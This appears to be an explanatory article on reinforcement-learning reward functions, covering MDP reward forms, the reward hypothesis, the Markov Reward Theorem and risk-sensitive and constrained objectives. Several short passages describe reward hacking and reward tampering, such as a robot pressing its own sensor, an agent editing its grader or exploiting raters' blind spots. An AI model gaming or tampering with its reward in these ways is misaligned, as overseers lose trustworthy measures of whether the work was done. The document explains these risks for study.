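# Reward Functions: Why the Same Action Can Earn Different Rewards, and What That Means for Specifying Goals

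## What a reward function is, and why one action can earn different rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. A reward function is the rule that turns what happens into a number, and training adjusts the program to increase the total of these numbers over time. For a chess program, the usual choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A robot learning to walk might earn a small reward at every moment, in proportion to its forward motion. Developers also train language models this way, using an automatic checker to score the model's attempts at maths problems or programming tasks.

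Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard vocabulary in a textbook chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The *agent* is the program that learns and decides, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment, called the *state*, and chooses an *action*. One step later, it receives a *reward*, which is always a single number, and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$.

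An action now can spoil or improve the chances of reward later, so the agent's target is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The *discount* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 at every step, for ever, sums to 10. (The assumption that maximising the average of such a sum can express any goal at all goes by the name of the reward hypothesis, and it has critics.)

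A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, combines a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of what follows each action in each state, a reward function and usually a discount. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. A designer who leaves one out has made the description incomplete without changing how the world works.

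### The forms of the reward function

Suppose a robot carries coffee to people at their desks. It stops at an occupied desk and releases the cup. The person takes it with probability 0.9, which earns +10, and the cup spills with probability 0.1, which earns −20. At an empty desk, the same action always earns −1 for a wasted trip.

The most complete way to write this down is $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the joint probability that the next state is $s'$ and the reward is $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

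| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| occupied desk | release | cup taken | +10 | 0.9 |
| occupied desk | release | cup spilt | −20 | 0.1 |
| empty desk | release | cup abandoned | −1 | 1 |

Everything else follows from this function by summing. To get the expected reward for an action in a state, weight every possible reward by its probability:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{r} r \sum_{s'} p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

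At the occupied desk, the average reward is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-20) = 7$, although no single handover earns 7. At the empty desk, the reward is always −1, so the average is also −1.

A finer form keeps the next state as a third argument:

$$r(s,a,s') = \sum_{r} r \, \frac{p(s', r \mid s, a)}{p(s' \mid s, a)}$$

This reward function gives +10 if the person takes the cup and −20 if it spills. Suppose a faulty sensor issues the reward, and it misses 20% of successful handovers and records 0 for them. The row for a taken cup then splits in two, with probability 0.72 for +10 and 0.18 for 0. The expected reward for a taken cup drops to $10 \times 0.72 / 0.9 = 8$, and the mean over all handovers drops from 7 to $0.72 \times 10 + 0.18 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-20) = 5.2$, even though the robot is as skilful as before and people get just as much coffee.

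The simplest form, $r(s)$, assigns a reward based only on the state. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013), which presents a method for searching through policies, writes rewards this way and calls the extension to actions trivial. For the coffee robot, this form works only if the states include "person holding cup", "coffee on the floor" and "cup abandoned", so that each outcome can have its own reward.

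The general form draws the next state and the reward together because a joint draw lets the reward depend on where the agent ends up. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022) point this out in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, where they list the places chance can enter an MDP (the policy, the transition and the reward). With separate draws, the coffee robot's mean reward would still be 7, but the reward would no longer depend on whether the cup spilled. In 9% of handovers the cup would spill and the robot would earn +10, and in another 9% the handover would be clean and the robot would earn −20.

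When only averages matter, the choice among the three shorter forms is mostly a matter of convenience. Ma and Yu (2018) show in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that reducing a richer reward function to a fixed $r(s,a)$ preserves the mean but loses the rest of the distribution. Their running example is a shop with room for two units of stock. When the shelf is empty, ordering two units costs 8, each sale brings in 8, and customers want none, one or two units with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The order therefore earns −8, 0 or +8, with a mean of 0, while ordering nothing always earns 0. After averaging, the two actions have the same immediate reward, even though only ordering two units can lose money.

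### Differences between states, and chance within a state

The statement that one action can earn different rewards conflates the claim that reward differs from state to state with the claim that reward is random even when the state stays the same.

The same action can earn different rewards in different states even when the rewards aren't random. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes a toy world with two locations, one of which has food. The action "stay" always earns +1 at the location with food and 0 at the other. The result of trying to move is random, because the agent sometimes slips and stays put, but the reward for trying is always 0, so random transitions don't have to produce random rewards.

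Language-model training offers a clearer example. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A special token ends the answer and earns 1 if the text contains a correct answer by then and 0 if it doesn't. Every other token earns 0. The same action can therefore earn the maximum reward in one state and nothing in another. Chance doesn't cause the difference, because adding a token to a text has exactly one possible result. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise assumes a deterministic *verifier*, the program or model that checks the answer and issues the reward. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) assumes noiseless reward "for simplicity", though real verifiers make mistakes.

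Santana's definition of the reward function also allows for chance: the same action can earn different rewards from the same state, and $r(s,a)$ is their mean. In Sutton and Barto's example of a robot that collects empty cans, the reward for searching depends on both the battery level and chance. With a full battery, searching earns some expected number of cans, $r_{\text{search}}$. With a low battery, it earns the same with probability $\beta$; otherwise the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot, for a reward of −3. The expected reward for searching on a low battery is therefore $\beta\, r_{\text{search}} - 3(1-\beta)$.

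Whether reward is random within a state depends on what the designer includes in the state. Suppose coffee spills exactly when the person has a loose grip on the cup. If the state is just "occupied desk", the reward for releasing the cup is random. If the designer splits it into "occupied desk, firm grip" and "occupied desk, loose grip", releasing the cup always earns +10 in the first and −20 in the second. Removing information from the state can also make a predictable reward random. Releasing the cup at an empty desk always earns −1, but if the state doesn't record whether anybody is sitting there and half the desks are empty, releasing the cup earns −1 half the time, +10 in 45% of cases and −20 in 5%, with a mean of 3.

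Ng and Jordan prove a general version of this. They start from the idea that a simulator with a built-in random-number generator could just as well receive its random numbers from outside. If an action leads to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3, the simulator can take a number $p$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and go to the first state if $p \le 1/3$ and to the second otherwise. Ng and Jordan then write an endless list of such numbers into the state before the first step, and each step uses one up. The state and the action now determine every transition, and the only randomness is in the initial draw of the list. For the coffee robot, the cup spills if the next number on the list is 0.1 or less.

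That handles random transitions, and Ma and Yu have a companion theorem for random rewards. They enlarge the state to record the last transition and its reward. The agent then receives the recorded reward one step late, with a correction for the discount. For the robot with the faulty sensor, releasing the cup leads to one of three enlarged states, with probabilities 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10, and each has a fixed reward. The return keeps its whole distribution, not only its mean. The randomness is now in the transition instead of the reward, and Ng and Jordan's construction would move it again, into the starting state.

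These theorems hold for any probabilities, including those of a fair coin, so the existence of a deterministic description is not evidence that the world contains a hidden cause. A better camera could detect a loose grip before the robot lets go. The next number on Ng and Jordan's list, by contrast, only represents the coin toss, and the policies in their construction never use it because they choose actions from the original part of the state alone. The reward can therefore be deterministic given the full state without this helping the agent, which needs facts it can observe before it chooses.

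An agent's uncertainty about its environment is different from the randomness of its return. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare et al., 2017) makes this distinction and traces the randomness to the reward, the transition and what follows from the next state. A new robot that has spilt one cup in three handovers might estimate its spill rate at a third. Practice will improve that estimate without changing the true rate of 0.1.

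### Where the variation comes from

The coffee robot can supply an instance of every source of variation that matters in practice.

| Source | In the cup example |
|---|---|
| A different state | Releasing the cup earns 7 on average at an occupied desk and −1 at an empty one. |
| A random transition | At the same desk, the person takes the cup (+10) or it spills (−20). |
| A random payout | The person takes the cup, and the sensor pays +10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. |
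| Hidden state | The person's grip is loose, the robot's camera cannot show it, and a handover that looks like all the others earns −20. |
| History | A second coffee for the same person earns 0, and the state has no record of the first. |
| An erring or disagreeing evaluator | Two people score the video; one records a clean handover (+10), the other mistakes a wobble for a spill (−20). |
| Interference with the scoring | The robot presses the sensor with its own gripper and collects +10 with the cup still in its hand. |

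The rows overlap, because a spill counts as a random transition to someone without data on grips but as a case of hidden state to someone with that data. History is also hidden state, though the agent once observed it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues' *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* allows the reward to depend on the entire history of observations and actions. In the cup example, adding one entry to the state, "already served", would make the reward Markov again.

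The faulty sensor belongs in two rows because it can be judged by two standards. Within the MDP, the 0.18 probability of "cup taken, reward 0" is as valid as any other entry in the table and describes how this environment assigns rewards. It is an error only relative to the reward the designer meant to give for a taken cup, and no amount of data on states, actions and rewards can reveal that intention. A robot that gets 0 for a clean handover can't tell whether the sensor is broken or the designer chose to give rewards at random, and its expected reward is 5.2 in both cases.

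Some variation in reward has no bearing on what the agent should do. In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich and colleagues (2018) study problems where the agent can't influence part of the state, and where the reward is a sum of two random terms, $r = r_{\text{exo}} + r_{\text{end}}$. The first term depends only on that part of the state, while the second also depends on the action. They prove that any policy that is optimal for the second term alone is optimal for the whole problem. If the coffee company added a bonus to every reward that rose and fell with the weather, the robot's rewards would vary from day to day, perhaps by far more than the difference between a good handover and a spill, but the best policy would stay the same. Removing the weather term would leave the learner with less noise to average out.

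Interference with the scoring differs from the other six because it depends on the robot's policy. The weather, the grip and the raters' eyesight stay much the same whatever the robot does, but the robot presses the sensor only if its policy leads it to. A policy that includes these presses earns more reward, so training will tend to make them more common. The same can happen with an evaluator's mistakes if the agent can learn what triggers them, for instance that raters mark a handover as clean whenever the robot's arm blocks the camera.

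### Reward, value, utility and the intended objective

Four quantities in this field go by similar names, and people often write "reward" for any of them.

*Value* is the expected return from a state under a given policy, $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. Unlike reward, which covers only the step just taken, value includes everything the agent can expect afterwards. Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a five-by-five grid where an agent moves at random with $\gamma = 0.9$. Any move from one special square earns 10 but puts the agent near the edge of the grid, where it tends to bump into the wall and receive −1 each time, so the square's value is only 8.8, less than the immediate reward. Any move from another special square earns 5 and puts the agent in a better position, so that square's value is 5.3, more than the immediate reward.

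Suppose the coffee robot, after a wasted stop at an empty desk, always goes on to an occupied one, hands over a second cup there and ends its shift. With a discount of 0.9, releasing the cup at the empty desk has a reward of −1 and a value of $-1 + 0.9 \times 7 = 5.3$. If a robot instead kept the second cup and earned 0 for that, releasing the first cup would still have a reward of −1, but its value would also be −1. The value of an action depends on the agent's later behaviour, but its reward under $r(s,a)$ does not. Santana also distinguishes value from return, which is what one particular run yields. For the first robot, the return is 8 if the second person takes the cup and −19 if it spills, and the value is the mean return over runs.

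*Utility* is a term from decision theory for how much somebody prefers one outcome to another. The introductory course text *AI Safety 101* describes it as a more general notion than reward, one that allows comparisons and trade-offs between whole states of the world. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, one can represent them by assigning a real number to each outcome and ranking gambles by their expected number. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto use this theorem to explain why rewards are real numbers, and they write "utility or reward function" as if the two were the same. Mathematically they are, but utility describes preferences that somebody already has, while a reward is an input to training that the designer chooses. A designer who assigns +10 to a good cup of coffee and −20 to a spill has decided that one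 spill cancels out two good cups, but the person whose keyboard is spilled on may think it cancels out fifty.

The last term is the *intended objective*, which is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses separate symbols for this objective and the reward the agent optimises. A true reward function $r^*$ expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. The agent has no access to it, and it is too complex to codify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy $\hat r$ instead. The person who built the coffee robot presumably wants people to have a hot drink when they would like one, but the robot earns reward when a cup changes hands. Handing over an empty cup earns the same reward with less risk of a spill.

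Singh and colleagues instead separate the reward function from the designer's standard, which they call a fitness function and use to score the agent's whole life. They then search for the reward function that leads a learning agent to the highest fitness. On this view, a mismatch between the reward and the objective is not in itself a defect.

### Who writes the reward, and where it is computed

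Someone has to produce the reward that diagrams of reinforcement learning show coming from the environment. For a long time, programmers did this by taking a score from a game or a distance from a physics simulator. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of training environments, describes a shift from such ready-made scores to rewards learned from people. Developers collect human choices between pairs of outputs, train a neural network to predict those choices, and use its prediction as the reward. Language models now write reward code as well. *RDA* (2026), short for Reward Design Agent, gives a language model the task instruction and the environment's source code, including the condition for success, and prompts it to write a reward function. After a training run, it gives the model the reward statistics and prompts it to revise the function. The result is a weighted sum of components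 with a large one-time reward for success.

For the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that sell tasks for training large language models. A task consists of a prompt and a *grader*, such as a set of unit tests or a second language model that judges the attempt against a rubric. Start-ups, data-labelling firms and the labs' own teams build these tasks, typically for $200 to $2,000 each. Buyers worry most about *reward hacking*, where a model raises its score without meeting the intended objective, and graders rarely work as intended when a model first attempts the task. The "reward function" for a current language model is therefore a large collection of smaller ones, written by many people and uneven in quality.

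All this code runs inside what the theory calls the environment. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used programming interface in which the environment is a software object with a method called `step`. The training program passes in an action, and the method works out the next state and returns a new observation and the reward $R(s,a,s')$. The same function call therefore simulates the physics and applies the designer's judgment of the result. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), on systems with several agents, explicitly states the convention that modeling an environment means defining its transition function and its reward function. Usage in industry is looser. Barber and Denain count the grader as part of the task and use "environment" for the tools, files and applications around the model, though they note that traditional terminology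 puts the reward function in the environment.

The convention can mislead in biology because an animal's reward signals arise in its own brain. Singh and colleagues try to fix this by dividing the environment into an external part, the world, and an internal part, which includes the body and the *critic* that issues the reward. The agent is then only part of the animal. They also distinguish a rewarding object, such as food, from the reward signal, which is the brain activity the object sets off. For the coffee robot, the reward is the number the sensor records, and the cup and the grateful colleague are only its usual causes.

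The convention follows Sutton and Barto's rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. They always place the reward computation there because it defines the task. The agent may still know exactly how the computation works, since the boundary marks the limit of its control, not its knowledge. This is a sensible modelling choice, but it doesn't prevent a real agent from interfering with its reward. A robot with an arm can reach a sensor, and a software agent that can run commands may be able to edit its grader. *AI Safety 101* calls this *reward tampering*, inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, and distinguishes it from gaming the reward function as written. The same mathematics can describe tampering. If the state includes the condition of the sensor, pressing the sensor becomes one more action at the occupied desk, with an expected reward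 of 10, compared with 7 for handing over the coffee.

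## The case for maximising average reward, and the objection from risk

An agent that maximises average reward values a risky handover with a mean reward of 7 the same as a certain reward of 7. Whether this is sensible depends on the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. According to Sutton, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time.

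If Sutton is right, random variation in reward is not a problem, because the reward values already reflect the designer's attitude to rare disasters. A designer who finds a 10% risk of a spill too high should raise the penalty. At −90 the mean reward for releasing the cup is 0, and with any harsher penalty the robot does better on average by keeping the cup and earning nothing.

*Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the bolder claim that we can understand every ability associated with intelligence as a means to maximising reward. Its example is a squirrel whose reward might be satiation. To stay fed through a winter, the squirrel must identify good nuts and remember where it hid them. Pursuing one simple goal therefore requires several abilities, and nobody has to write a separate objective for sight or memory.

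The two claims are separate, since a reward could express every goal even if training on the right reward would never produce a squirrel's abilities. This section is mostly about Sutton's claim, which matters more to anyone who has to specify a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists Sutton's claim as one of three implicit assumptions that researchers should relax.

### From preferences to a reward

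*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis itself.

The argument starts from *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. A goal is a preference relation over gambles on histories, and $A \succsim B$ means gamble $A$ is at least as good as gamble $B$. The goal does not refer to the environment, which only determines which histories can happen and how likely they are. One policy is better than another if, from some point onwards, the histories it produces are always preferable.

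Von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions are four axioms about such preferences:

- *Completeness.* For any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. Indifference counts as a judgment, but having no view does not. The philosopher Ruth Chang doubts that people can always compare values such as justice and mercy.
- *Transitivity.* If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
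- *Independence.* Suppose two identical coins both yield $C$ on tails, and one yields $A$ on heads where the other yields $B$. The designer should prefer the first coin exactly when she prefers $A$ to $B$, however the coins are weighted.
- *Continuity.* If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ on histories whose expected value ranks every gamble correctly. That already gives a reward. When a step $t$ follows a history $h$, pay the agent the change in utility:

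$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Adding up these rewards cancels the intermediate terms, leaving the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. The reward hypothesis therefore needs only the classical axioms if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. But computing such a reward can require a complete memory of the past.

For a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. It relies on a trick for expressing the size of a preference without using numbers. To say that $A$ beats $B$ by as much as $C$ beats $D$, say that an even gamble on $A$ and $D$ is as good as an even gamble on $B$ and $C$. Uneven gambles express other ratios in the same way. The axiom, *temporal $\gamma$-indifference*, is that putting the same step $t$ in front of both $A$ and $B$ multiplies the gap between them by some factor $\gamma(t)$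 between 0 and 1:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)} B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)} A$$

With $\gamma(t) = 1$, this means that if a fair coin will decide which of two histories happens, and the designer has to add one extra step to the start of one of them, she shouldn't care which one she delays. This holds even if she likes one history far better than the other.

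The main result now takes a few lines. Set $u$ of the empty history to 0, let $A$ be a history $h$ and $B$ the empty history, and write $r(t)$ for $u(t)$. Taking utilities on both sides of the axiom and multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

This is the familiar sum of reward now and discounted reward later. The *Markov Reward Theorem* is that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms, and it has a computer-checked proof in the language Lean. The reward is unique up to scale. The preferences also determine the discount, so a designer who picks $\gamma = 0.99$ because it trains well has changed the goal.

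A small case shows how the fifth axiom can fail. Suppose a coffee for Ann is worth 10, a coffee for Bo is worth 10, and one each is worth 20, but two for Ann are still worth only 10. These preferences can satisfy the four classical axioms perfectly well. The formula, however, needs $10 + 10\gamma = 20$ when Bo's coffee follows Ann's and $10 + 10\gamma = 10$ when Ann gets a second one, and no single discount on the first step does both. Recording in the state who has had coffee removes the conflict. (Abel and colleagues' counterexamples from 2021, which are preferences over policies that no Markov reward expresses, break either this axiom or the rule for comparing policies.)

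Given the theorem, the argument is about whether to accept the axioms. One objection is that people often violate them, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented at length. Bowling and colleagues answer that how people behave in pursuit of a goal is separate from how the goal can be expressed. That distinction is fair, but a designer usually has to learn the preferences by asking people or watching them, so the preferences the designer gets will contain the same inconsistencies.

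### When the designer sees more than the agent

So far, the designer and the agent have observed the same things, which is rare in practice. Bowling and colleagues therefore apply the theorem again to the designer's own stream of observations, which may include the agent's actions and facts that the agent never sees. If the designer's preferences over histories of her own observations satisfy the five axioms, there is a Markov reward that is an exact function of what she sees.

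A reward can look random to the agent even when the designer can see what determines it. Suppose the designer has a ceiling camera that shows how firmly people grip their cups. Her reward for a handover then involves no chance, but every handover is a gamble for the robot because it can't see the grip. Maximising average reward is still the right policy by the designer's standard, because her utility ranks gambles by their expected value.

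Discounting also makes identical actions earn different rewards. In this version of the theorem, the designer applies the discounts before passing the reward on, so the agent only has to add up what it receives. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a clean handover earns 10 at the first step and about 3.5 at the eleventh. A robot without a clock would receive smaller rewards for the same good work over time, and nothing it could observe would explain the change.

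The designer's observations can also include a record of the past, so a reward that depends on history in the agent's terms can be Markov in the designer's.

### The objection from risk

Many people would accept a somewhat lower average reward in exchange for a smaller chance of disaster, and a standard reward function seems unable to represent that preference.

Bowling and colleagues discuss a minimal example in which an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 from a fair coin toss, then chooses between a further reward of 0 or 1. A policy's score is the mean of its total reward minus $k$ times the variance, so a larger $k$ means more caution.

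| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | $1.5 - 0.25k$ |
| Always choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $0.5 - 0.25k$ |
| Choose the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When $k$ exceeds 2, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, which requires remembering it. Among policies without memory, none beats always choosing 1, even if randomising is allowed. If the state at the second step doesn't include the first reward, no Markov reward can make the best policy uniquely optimal. Choosing 1 would have the same expected reward whether the first reward was 0 or 1, so whatever is best after a 0 would also be best after a 1.

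The standard reply is to enlarge the state to include the first reward. "I have 0 so far" and "I have 1 so far" then become different states, in which a Markov reward can favour different actions. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and recommend this solution.

The cure produces the policy, but the score also breaks Independence, which the cure doesn't fix. Take $k = 4$. A certain total of 1 scores 1, and an even gamble on 1 or 2 scores $1.5 - 4 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, so the certain 1 ranks higher. Suppose we mix each option, half and half, with a certain total of 2. The certain 1 becomes an even gamble on 1 or 2, which scores 0.5. The gamble becomes a quarter chance of 1 and a three-quarter chance of 2, which scores $1.75 - 4 \times 0.1875 = 1$. The ranking has flipped, so no utility function on histories can reproduce the score's rankings, however much memory one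 allows.

The enlarged state still works because the mean minus $k$ times the variance can be maximised as an average. Variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number $c$. For the right $c$, the agent can therefore maximise the average of $G - k(G - c)^2$, where $G$ is the total reward. With $k = 4$ and $c = 1$, totals of 0, 1 and 2 are worth −4, 1 and −2, so an agent that knows its first reward will choose the opposite one next to bring the total to 1. But the right $c$ is the mean total under the policy the agent is supposed to find, so the designer can write this reward only after solving the problem or searching over values of $c$.

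A better reply from defenders of the hypothesis is that penalising variance is a strange goal. Suppose the first reward was 1. The choice is now between a certain total of 1 and a certain total of 2, and 2 is plainly better. The "cautious" policy still takes the 1, to reduce the gap between the total and what it would have been if the coin had landed the other way. This violates what Bowling and colleagues call *Sequential Consistency*, the principle that which continuation of a history is better shouldn't depend on alternative pasts that never happened. The principle follows from Independence, and they think it is much harder to reject. They use it to argue against constrained objectives, but it counts just as strongly against penalising variance.

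The case for maximising average reward doesn't rule out caution in general. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that most people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000, since the second million adds less than the first. A *concave* utility, one that rises more slowly as the total grows, captures this preference and satisfies all four classical axioms. But Skalse and Abate prove that a designer generally can't get the same effect by writing a different Markov reward. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order and the discount is at least 0.5, the return under one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the return under the other. One return therefore can't be a curved version of the other, which rules out the exponential, isoelastic and quadratic utilities that economists normally use for risk aversion.

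The result is weaker for real environments, which permit only some of the conceivable trajectories it covers. In an environment shaped like a tree, where no two paths ever meet, the designer can transform the return however she likes. Skalse and Abate reply that she would need to know the environment in detail and that the reward would induce different behaviour in other environments.

They also keep the discount constant, whereas the Markov Reward Theorem lets it vary from step to step, which is enough to allow exponential utility again. For example, the utility $1 - 2^{-x}$, where $x$ is an undiscounted total of rewards that are never negative, can be reproduced by replacing each reward of 1 with a reward of ½ and a discount of ½ on everything that follows. Two of the original rewards then come to $½ + ½ \times ½ = ¾$, which is exactly $1 - 2^{-2}$. An agent with this goal is averse to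 risk but needs no memory, because past gains scale down all remaining rewards by the same factor. With most other concave utilities, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent already has.

### What a larger state costs

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop the enlarged state into a general method. They add one number to it, the *stock*, which is a starting value plus the reward so far, rescaled at each step to undo the discount. For a goal of the form "maximise the average of $f(\text{stock} + \text{return})$", and leaving discounting aside, the agent's reward at each step is

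$$f(\text{new stock}) - f(\text{old stock})$$

This is the history-dependent reward $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$ again, with a single number standing in for the whole history.

Suppose an agent should collect exactly three apples. Its stock starts at −3, each apple adds 1, and the reward is the change in $f(x) = -|x|$, where $x$ is the stock. Each of the first three apples then earns +1 and the fourth earns −1, so the same action is rewarded until the agent has three apples and penalised after that. The same trained agent will collect two apples if its stock starts at −2.

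Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the conversion to an ordinary reward works only if the goal is the average of some function $f$ and, where there is discounting, $f$ also behaves well when one rescales its input. A goal such as "any chance of a negative total is equally unacceptable" has no equivalent reward, even when the state includes the stock.

Even when the method works, it gives the agent more to learn. With ten states and a hundred possible totals, the agent has to learn what to do in a thousand situations. It also needs its running total while it acts, so someone has to keep computing rewards after training. Still, learning a policy that depends on one extra number is easier than learning one that depends on the entire history, which can be intractable.

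Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, accept similar complications to pursue a goal that doctors may find natural. A physician with a cautious patient might want to maximise the 0.10 quantile of health gains, the improvement that the patient has at least a 90% chance of reaching. The best policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, so Li and colleagues add a variable that tracks past performance and use it to make the treatment plan bolder or more conservative over time. Their algorithm solves a small optimisation problem for each state, action and quantile, and it assumes finitely many states, actions and random outcomes. A single pass gives the best achievable result for every quantile. They apply it to deciding when to start HIV treatment, and they recommend comparing its results with those of the ordinary policy to see whether risk makes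 enough difference to account for.

### Learning the whole distribution

A natural thought is that an agent would handle risk better if it learned more than the average. Standard methods learn the expected return of each action by means of Bellman's equation, according to which the value of an action is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* removes the expectations and treats the return $Z$ as a random quantity:

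$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S', A')$$

The $D$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. For releasing a cup at an occupied desk, a standard learner learns the single number 7, while a *distributional* learner learns a distribution with most of its probability at +10 and the rest at −20.

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos built an agent of this kind in 2017 and achieved the best results of the time on a suite of Atari games. The agent's policy still picks the action with the highest *mean*, without regard to risk, and they credit the gains to more stable learning. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and an equal chance of $1 + \epsilon$ or $-1 + \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the gamble gives 1.01 or −0.99, and the optimal policy takes it because the average is 0.01.

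Distributions are harder to learn than means, as the same example shows. If the learner's estimates for the gamble are too low by 0.02, it estimates the mean as −0.01 and the agent switches to the certain 0. The return distribution predicted one step earlier then changes from two spikes, each about 1 away from zero, to a single spike at zero, although its mean moves by only 0.01. In general, the learner's means converge quickly to the right values, but its distributions may never converge.

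To use more of the distribution than its mean, the designer has to add a rule. A common one is to maximise *conditional value-at-risk*, the average over the worst outcomes. For the coffee robot, the worst 20% of handovers consist of the 10% that end in a spill and another 10% that go well, so their average is $(-20 + 10)/2 = -5$. A robot that maximises this average would keep the cup and earn 0, although handing it over earns 7 on average. Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to optimise this measure with the stock in the state by searching over starting values, though the range to search has to be set case by case. They also describe an optimistic counterpart that averages the best outcomes, which suits searches for new algorithms because the failures can be discarded.

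They test the combination of stock and distributions in an agent that can play the video game Pong to a requested score. Its network takes the stock as an input and predicts the distribution of the return, and the agent picks the action with the best average of $f$. The caution, or here the restraint, comes entirely from $f$. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), which compares different ways of writing goals down, accordingly lists the distributional approach as having the same expressive power as plain Markov reward.

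### Constraints and several objectives

Goals often come with conditions. Suppose a robot can work a shift carefully, with 5 deliveries and no spills, or fast, with 10 deliveries and 2 spills. The company wants as many deliveries as possible with no more than one spill per shift *on average*. Always working fast breaks the limit, so always working carefully is better. But the robot can do better still by tossing a fair coin each morning to choose between the two, which averages 7.5 deliveries and exactly one spill per shift.

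Bowling and colleagues use a case of this type to show that constrained objectives can violate two of the classical axioms. Under Independence, if careful beats fast, then careful also beats an even mixture of careful and fast, and here it doesn't. Continuity also fails. It requires some mixture of the coin toss and fast to be exactly as good as careful, because the coin toss is best, careful is second and fast is last. But adding any extra fast shifts to the coin toss breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than careful.

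A penalty for spills doesn't solve the problem, because no fixed penalty makes the coin toss the unique best choice. If the penalty for each spill is worth less than 2.5 deliveries, the robot should always work fast, and if it is worth more, the robot should always be careful. At exactly 2.5, all policies tie, including the one that works fast every day.

This goal also conflicts with Sequential Consistency. When the coin comes up "fast", the robot is about to spill two cups, which a limit of one spill applied to that day alone would forbid. Whether this discredits the goal depends on what the company meant. For a cleaning budget, it makes sense to care about the average over many shifts. If the company meant that no single shift should ever have more than one spill, the conflict disappears, and Ávila Pires and colleagues can express the goal by adding a running count of spills to the state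 and penalising only the excess. The reward framework can therefore express a limit on what actually happens if the state has enough memory, but it can't always express a limit on an average.

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about several objectives. Suppose there are $k$ separate rewards and some rule for ranking policies by their expected returns on each. If any single Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum does:

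$$R(s,a) = w_1 R_1(s,a) + \cdots + w_k R_k(s,a)$$

Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out maximising the worst of the $k$ returns, putting one objective strictly ahead of another, and maximising one return once another has reached a threshold. The theorem is related to one by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that under similar conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

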